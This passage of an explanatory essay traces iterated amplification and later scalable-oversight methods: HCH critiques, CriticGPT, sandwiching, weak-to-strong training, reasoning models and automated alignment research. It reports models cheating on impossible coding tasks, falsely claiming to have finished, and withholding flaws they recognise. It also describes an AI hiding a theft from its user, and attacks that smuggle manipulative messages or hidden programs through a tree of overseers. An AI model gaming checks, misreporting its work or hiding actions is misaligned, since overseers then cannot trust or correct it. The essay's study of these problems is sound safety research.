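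Christiano wanted each person in the tree to see very little at a time, so that nobody could slip in a message designed to manipulate them. Dai objected that people who see only fragments become literal-minded, while those who see enough to use their judgement are open to manipulation. A capable system could try to learn helpfulness from outside experts instead, but the same tradeoff would come up in its conversations with them.

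A user might ask an AI to make some money, and it might break into a bank without realising that the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, not a failure of corrigibility. Hiding the theft because it expected the user to stop it would be a failure of corrigibility. He hoped that if an AI never hid things for that reason, its users would be able to correct its other mistakes. This distinction makes corrigibility easier to achieve, but it also means that a corrigible AI could do serious damage by accident.

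Christiano called Dai's objection "reasonable but not decisive" and acknowledged that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. Dai later added a note saying that he and Christiano had used the word "corrigibility" differently. A forum post from November 2025 still links to the objection, in a discussion of problems the post's author had tried to explain to others.

Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that restricting what each person sees might not protect the tree as a whole. If people can pass messages, they can use one to hold the contents of a computer's memory and another to track its place in the program. The tree could then run any program, including a harmful one that an attacker had hidden in the original question. The attack would also be harder to notice because each person would see only a harmless-looking step. Langlois didn't claim this was fatal, but he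 wasn't sure what the method offered that others didn't.

The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for explaining a design constraint that Christiano expected to make people less optimistic. Saunders later worked on Ought's experiments, so he evidently still thought the idea was worth testing. Christiano said the entries had clarified his thinking. He published the results on puzzles that October.

Wentworth later described how a tree might go wrong without any attacker. Someone far down ignores their question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some claim, and adds a catchy argument for it. Others find it convincing and pass it up. If one person in a thousand did this in a tree of 1,111,111 people, there would be more than 1,100 such messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top, whether or not it was true. The existing experiments used trees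 far too small to show whether this would happen. Ought's judges did accept a false claim about a banned film although no one in the tree meant harm, but they were evaluating an argument that someone had written to mislead them.

### Do hard problems divide?

Wentworth's broader attack in 2022 was on factored cognition itself. He called it a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions and said his considered views were kinder. He drew on three kinds of evidence:

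- **Organisations.** Most people in bureaucracies are decent and want to help, he argued, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordinating people is hard.
- **Ought's relay experiment.** A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem.
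- **Pairs of specialists.** A lawyer knows how to write contracts and a business owner knows what the contract is for. A business owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually write a better one than the two of them together.

The relay is weaker evidence than Wentworth suggested. He thought the published results matched the participant's story, but players had spent little time on most problems, and some had made useful progress from other people's notes. Shah had also predicted the poor results, so they gave him little reason to change his mind. He had guessed that one of the problems would take a relay over 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or more than 250 hours of work split among 1,500 people.

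Shah thought a tree of model copies would differ from a bureaucracy in three ways. The copies would have no office politics. Developers could put enormous effort into one good procedure for working together and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And after 100 rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions, the tree would correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, so experience with companies might not apply. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said the procedure should then be central to the proposals and researchers should test it on people. On size, he said bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

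Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, argued that many problems in organisations come from people having different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still struggled to coordinate. Another reader described a shared house during the pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They trusted each other completely, but the price let them judge how much a risk mattered without a long discussion. Dai answered that the effort of communicating might not matter much in a tree with unlimited free labour.

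One reader with engineering experience argued that more labour might not help. He said ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project. He had seen problems with a laser that were best solved by changing an algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't have thought of. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, however willing they were. The only answer I find in the discussion is Shah's hope for better procedures.

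Wentworth's criticism came too late to explain why anyone left. Ought had stopped its experiments with people in 2019, and Christiano had begun to move on in 2020. Wentworth believed that Ought's experiments had helped change Christiano's mind. He recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when they failed, and Christiano answering that he would return to more foundational research. But Christiano's published reasons concerned inaccessible information and obfuscated arguments, which would be problems even if people were good at dividing up work.

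### Small gains and growing errors

Wentworth's examples show that dividing work is inefficient, but amplification can work despite a lot of waste. Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2018 that collaboration only has to help "at all".

That is true of a single round. Over many rounds, the gain from amplification also has to exceed the loss from distillation, because X generally performs slightly worse than the amplified system it imitates. Suppose amplification improves performance by 10% and distillation then loses 5% of the result. Each round gains about 4.5%, and performance doubles in 16 rounds. If distillation loses 10%, each round ends 1% below where it began, and after 50 rounds X has lost nearly 40% of its original performance.

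Christiano had a proposal for controlling errors, called reliability amplification, in which several copies answer and vote. The simplest version takes the majority of three answers. Suppose each answer depends on two subanswers, and all errors are independent:

| Subanswers that are wrong | Single answers that are wrong | Majority votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 15% | 27.8% | 18.8% |

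Errors shrink from one round to the next in the first case and grow in the second, with the threshold at about 11%. Voting also triples the number of answers needed, and as one reader pointed out, it makes a wrong answer more likely on any question that most copies get wrong. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so the assumption that their errors are independent is optimistic.

The claim that any benefit from collaboration is enough therefore holds only if the gains outweigh these losses. They did in the 2018 puzzles, where the program always split questions correctly. But training OpenAI's book model on the higher levels of its tree produced no measurable gain, and recursion without hints made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics. One independent researcher adapted the 2018 set-up to measure how an overseer's failures spread through training, but left the field in 2020 and published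 the project as it stood.

### Keeping up with other methods

Christiano set a strict standard for competitiveness. He wanted a safe version of each powerful technique, such as reinforcement learning, that worked nearly as well and whose overhead became a negligible share of the total as systems grew. During the prize discussion, he said that a constant overhead, even one equal to the resources the unsafe system used, would make him pessimistic and be enough to win the prize. If the overhead grew faster than the resources the unsafe system used, the approach was doomed. In the puzzle experiments that Christiano and colleagues published later that year, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. That is fine for a first experiment, but it would have failed his standard if the ratio had stayed the same in larger systems.

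Dai doubted that amplification could match reinforcement learning on problems that need creative insight. A mathematician may suddenly see a solution after months of work without knowing how she found it, so she can't tell her helpers how to look. A network trained on results could develop its own ways of searching. Christiano replied that amplification could learn to search as AlphaZero does, and that the hard part was keeping the search from finding something harmful.

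Saunders explained how this might work for finding a string of zeros and ones that passes some test, where each extra digit doubles the number of possibilities. By practising on short strings, the model could learn to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution, and the helpers could then try the most promising beginnings of longer strings first. Dai objected that the model might instead learn a shortcut that a person wouldn't know how to apply to longer strings, such as a way to produce a list of complete guesses. Saunders agreed that some shortcuts wouldn't carry over, but thought the method could keep making progress if enough of them did.

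Dai also pointed out that a competitor could use amplification with larger pieces, making its system more capable but less safe. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular techniques, not everything a less careful developer might do. This is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but developers who used the safer version would still have to compete with those who didn't.

Hubinger also thought imitative amplification would fall behind if important tasks needed flashes of insight that a tree of people couldn't reproduce.

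Christiano's argument about inaccessible information is a more general version of the same worry, and it led him to imitative generalisation. Later evidence on the size of the gap is limited, and the clearest comparison comes from debate. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with competition mathematics, training through debate came within three percentage points of training directly on the correct answers. The gap could be much larger on tasks where nobody has the correct answers, but direct training on those tasks would also have to rely on an imperfect measure of success.

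## Do later oversight methods and reasoning models still use iterated amplification?

Later methods use parts of iterated amplification, but hardly any use all of it. In the full method, a model helps a person, the model is trained on the result, the cycle repeats, and human judgement decides throughout what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's later work on oversight kept the model's help and the human judgement but did not train the model on the result. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are trained in repeated cycles, but they learn mostly from automatic checks rather than human judgement. Amplification was invented for tasks that neither people nor programs can judge well, and those tasks are still largely unsolved.

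### Critics that help people judge

After the book project, some of the same OpenAI researchers tried a simpler way to help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise some aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. One summary said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

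In the main experiment, paid labellers looked for as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages about 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Some worked without help, while others saw eight criticisms written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws when the model suggested criticisms. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with this help and 54% without it, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They found the flaws deliberately hidden in misleading summaries 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. To check whether labellers were accepting bad criticisms because the model suggested them, the people who wrote the misleading summaries reviewed the flaws labellers had found. They considered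 71% of the flaws found with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those found without it. This suggests that the help led labellers to more real flaws.

In part of this test, the model had to point out mistakes in its own work. As models grew, their summaries became harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. They could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to say what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. This is a small, measurable case of the problem ARC was working on, in which a model knows something but doesn't report it.

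OpenAI didn't train the summariser on the improved ratings, so the experiment tested only the first half of the amplification cycle. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeff Wu, made this work part of a larger plan. It named recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification as techniques OpenAI wanted to use, but said the main direction was based on recursive reward modelling, with the book summaries and self-critiques as examples. It warned that AI assistants could amplify even subtle biases of their own. In the plan's last stage, AI systems would do alignment research and people would check it, which OpenAI expected to be substantially easier than producing it.

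CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code, moved the idea closer to OpenAI's products. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT and inserted subtle bugs. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
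3. They compared several criticisms of the altered code, knowing which bug a good one should mention.
4. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT trained on its predictions.

Planting the bugs solved a problem Ought had run into with film reviews. The people rating the criticisms knew in advance about at least one real mistake, so they didn't have to work out from the argument alone whether it was there.

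Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of other contractors in 63% of cases for naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% for planted ones. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

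McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecking the answer lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference is impressive, but it combines the effects of choosing which answers to recheck and telling people what to look for.

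Nobody had yet shown that these better ratings would produce a better ChatGPT. The proper test, training one model with the criticisms and another without them, was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. They described their work as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and didn't know when a second step would make sense.

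A single criticism may also provide most of the benefit of a longer debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker model judged solutions to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved its judgements in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Leaving out the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. People could also check less when given a critic, so a weak critic could do more harm than it appears to.

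### Comparing helped non-experts with experts

Ought often could not tell whether an experiment had failed because of the method or the task. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed working with models that already knew more than some people about a subject. In the resulting "sandwiching" experiments, the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts score the result.

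For example, a model could read a scientific paper while its supervisors saw only the abstract. People who had read the paper would then check the answers. If the supervisors did badly, the researchers would change the method and try again with the same standard for success.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early scalable oversight experiment with two sets of difficult questions. They used the simplest strategy they could, letting people question an unreliable chatbot. People with the chatbot answered more accurately than either people or the chatbot alone. They presented this as a proof of concept for the experimental design. The strategy did not use iterated amplification's tree of questions.

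Sandwiching's main limitation is that someone has to know the right answers, so a method can pass every test and still fail on tasks that no expert can do. The non-experts in these tests may be a poor substitute for experts facing such tasks, because a model trained on human writing has learned from experts but has no such source for work that nobody has done. The tests can still rule methods out, since a method that can't bring non-experts up to expert level is unlikely to do better when there are no experts.

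### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a large model trains on labels from a smaller model that are often wrong. The smaller model stands for human overseers of an AI more capable than they are. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts this as a form of sandwiching, although the method doesn't try to help the overseer supervise better.

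The hope is that the larger model already knows how to do the task and that the labels mainly show it which task to do. It might then ignore some of the teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct answers. If the student gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap. If it copies the teacher's mistakes perfectly, it also gets 60% and recovers none of the gap.

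A student that learns what is true and one that learns what its teacher would say may give the same answers on nearly all the training examples, as with the two reporters in ARC's vault. Amplification aims to improve the teacher so that this difference matters less. Weak-to-strong training relies on the student learning what is true, perhaps with some adjustment to the training, so the central question is how models generalise.

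Anthropic has since had AI agents look for better training methods of this kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents propose ideas and run experiments on their own. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Both models in the test were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the result on a production model. The agents could also measure their progress against known correct answers, which developers wouldn't have if the student knew more than anyone else.

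### Reasoning models and the amplification loop

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in 2024, was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Several writers soon noticed a resemblance to iterated amplification. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, made the most detailed comparison. A developer could start with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o and amplify it by letting it reason for a long time. The developer could then train a new model to reach the same conclusions without the reasoning, let that model reason for a long time too, and repeat the process.

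Parts of this were already happening. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for the next model, because whenever o1 solved a problem, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train its successor on the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek similarly used about 600,000 examples of reasoning from an earlier model to train its base model again when making its reasoning model R1.

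The two steps do correspond to amplification and distillation, and they resemble AlphaGo Zero even more closely. Ord gave AlphaGo Zero's ratings after 40 days of training, using the scale for Go players, on which the best humans are in the low 3,000s. The network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 alone, which is about the level of a human professional. Training had made the network very strong, but it never caught up with its amplified version.

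Ord wasn't sure the loop would work for language models. It might soon stop producing improvements, need ever larger models to absorb what the last one had worked out, or take too long per round. Researchers also disagreed in 2025 about what the training added. Some thought it mostly helped a model quickly find answers it could already have found in many attempts, while others reported that it extended the range of problems a model could solve. If the first group is right about a given method, one round of distillation may be useful but leave little new to amplify in the next.

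The main difference from Christiano's proposal is how the developer picks the better answers. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A checking program can then pick out the correct answers for training. Without one, the developer would have about three correct answers among the 64 and no obvious way to find them.

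In mathematics and programming, developers often have a check of this kind, such as a known answer or a set of tests. The reasoning loop therefore belongs with expert iteration, where the rules of the game determine who won. *o1 a technical primer* noted that o1 improved greatly in subjects with clear right answers but stagnated in more subjective ones, such as creative writing. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario about AI progress, similarly said that early versions of iterated amplification had worked for years on easily checked tasks, because amplifying a model often requires some access to the truth. In the scenario, the loop spreads to other tasks in early 2027, once models can judge quality well enough.

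A reasoning model also doesn't consult a person about how to split a problem. It may divide the problem into steps, but it chooses them because they tend to earn reward, and rewarding the final answer can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Christiano's argument for safety depended on an overseer with good aims at every stage, and a set of tests can't replace that overseer. The success of reasoning models is strong evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own better answers can work, but we can infer little from it about whether the process would preserve a person's intentions.

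One developer, the San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito, does use the name. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company described amplification as using extra computation to produce better answers, with techniques similar to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. It then trained the model to reach those better answers directly. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reported that the company's largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. Deep Cogito said it had spent less than $3.5 million in total on its eight models.

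Successful distillation should shorten reasoning without reducing performance. Deep Cogito also said its method wasn't restricted to tasks with checkable answers, but it didn't explain how to determine which answer is better when neither can be checked. It called the method an alignment strategy, but the results it published were benchmark scores for ability. Based on the published description, the method uses iterated amplification to make models more capable, without the human overseer who was supposed to keep them aligned.

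### Training without an answer key

Most real work can't be checked automatically, so developers often use a model as the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, training in areas such as creative writing and experiment design relies heavily on ratings by human experts, models, or both. Human ratings are expensive, and a model in training can learn to exploit a model judge.

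A common remedy is a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. For a question about chest pain, the judge might award five points if the answer tells the user when to call an ambulance, three if it asks about other symptoms, and two if it avoids guessing at a dose of medicine. An answer that does only the first two scores 8 out of 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used such scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) to train models on medical and scientific questions. Their best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of health advice, than training with a model judge that gave only an overall rating. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

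Rubrics are factored evaluation with a single layer. Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole answer, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics especially helped smaller judge models. The larger gain was on HealthBench, which also marks answers with rubrics, so some of it may come from training with the same kind of grading as the test. A model gets no reward for anything the rubric leaves out, a weakness that Leike and colleagues identified in recursive reward modelling in 2018.

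Later work mostly combines or refines these signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that automatic checks and rubrics worked better together than alone. Some rubrics for mathematics penalise faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss. In October, *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a group of model judges to supply the reward and made their disagreement part of the training signal. This seems better than averaging out the disagreement, though it won't reveal mistakes the judges share.

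*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps human supervision but asks experts only to rule out wrong answers. A heart specialist may not be able to identify a disease but can often say that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out option, so if it picks that option on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30%. Researchers can therefore estimate the model's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. They also used the experts' labels to design workflows for AI agents automatically. The method divides knowledge between people, as factored cognition does, but it needs a fixed list of options.

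The table compares these methods with the original proposal, along with OpenAI's book summaries and Google DeepMind's training through debate.

| Method | Do models help the overseer? | Does the model train on the improved result? | Does the cycle repeat? | What sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, as proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | A person helped by models |
| Book summaries (2021) | Partly, by condensing the text below | Yes, but not to summarise a book in one pass | Partly, moving up the tree | People judging one step at a time |
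| Self-critique and CriticGPT | Yes | Not tested | No | People helped by a critic |
| Sandwiching (2022 study) | Yes | No | No | Non-experts helped by a model, scored against known answers |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | It trains on the weak labels | Not in the basic method | A weaker model |
| Reasoning models | No | Yes | Yes, at least from one model to the next | Mostly automatic checks |
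| Cogito models | Not explained | Yes | Yes | Not explained where there is no check |
| Rubric rewards | A model usually does the judging | Yes | Not with a stronger judge each time | Written criteria |
| Debate training (2026) | Yes, but the overseer is a model | Yes | Only with a fixed judge | A weaker model |

Among the experiments with people, the book project still comes closest to iterated amplification. Later systems are far more capable, but their developers have mostly made progress by replacing the human overseer or skipping the training that would show whether the overseer's improved judgement helps.

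### Where the laboratories are stuck

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he continued to work on the problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good answer, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks Anthropic had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning. If so, the difficulty comes before distillation, because thinking for longer doesn't produce a better answer for the model to learn from.

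AI agents have done better on alignment problems where progress can be scored. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This work is close to the last stage of OpenAI's 2022 plan, but the agents could use benchmarks to check whether they were succeeding.

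Someone still has to decide whether good benchmark results mean that a model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that people are systematically bad at such judgements, even when no AI is trying to sabotage the research. The authors, who all work at the UK's AI Security Institute, include Irving, the main developer of debate. They thought it unclear whether recursive reward modelling, debate or iterated amplification would work for such judgements, for two reasons.

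The first is that the pieces of a safety assessment may be no easier to judge than the whole. One piece might be to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the real model, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the full assessment. Splitting the work would still help if each piece were easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues said nobody knows how often that holds for alignment research. Ought was asking much the same question in 2018.

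Combining the separate results is also hard. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is around 10%. Even if each paper stated its own uncertainty accurately, anyone who combined them as independent evidence could be misled. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no good way to handle this. Christiano's imitative generalisation ran into the same problem when people had to judge thousands of connected claims.

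The alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, then trust the agents to generalise. This shares a weakness with weak-to-strong training, because developers can't confirm that it worked without a way to judge the harder task. Agents also face pressure to produce research that looks right, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cited company tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29%.

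They proposed several experiments that don't require waiting for superhuman researchers. As in sandwiching, non-experts could judge work that experts already understand, but the work would involve evidence that overlaps in complicated ways. Agents could try to reach the conclusions of research projects too recent to be in their training data. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with an agent's help.
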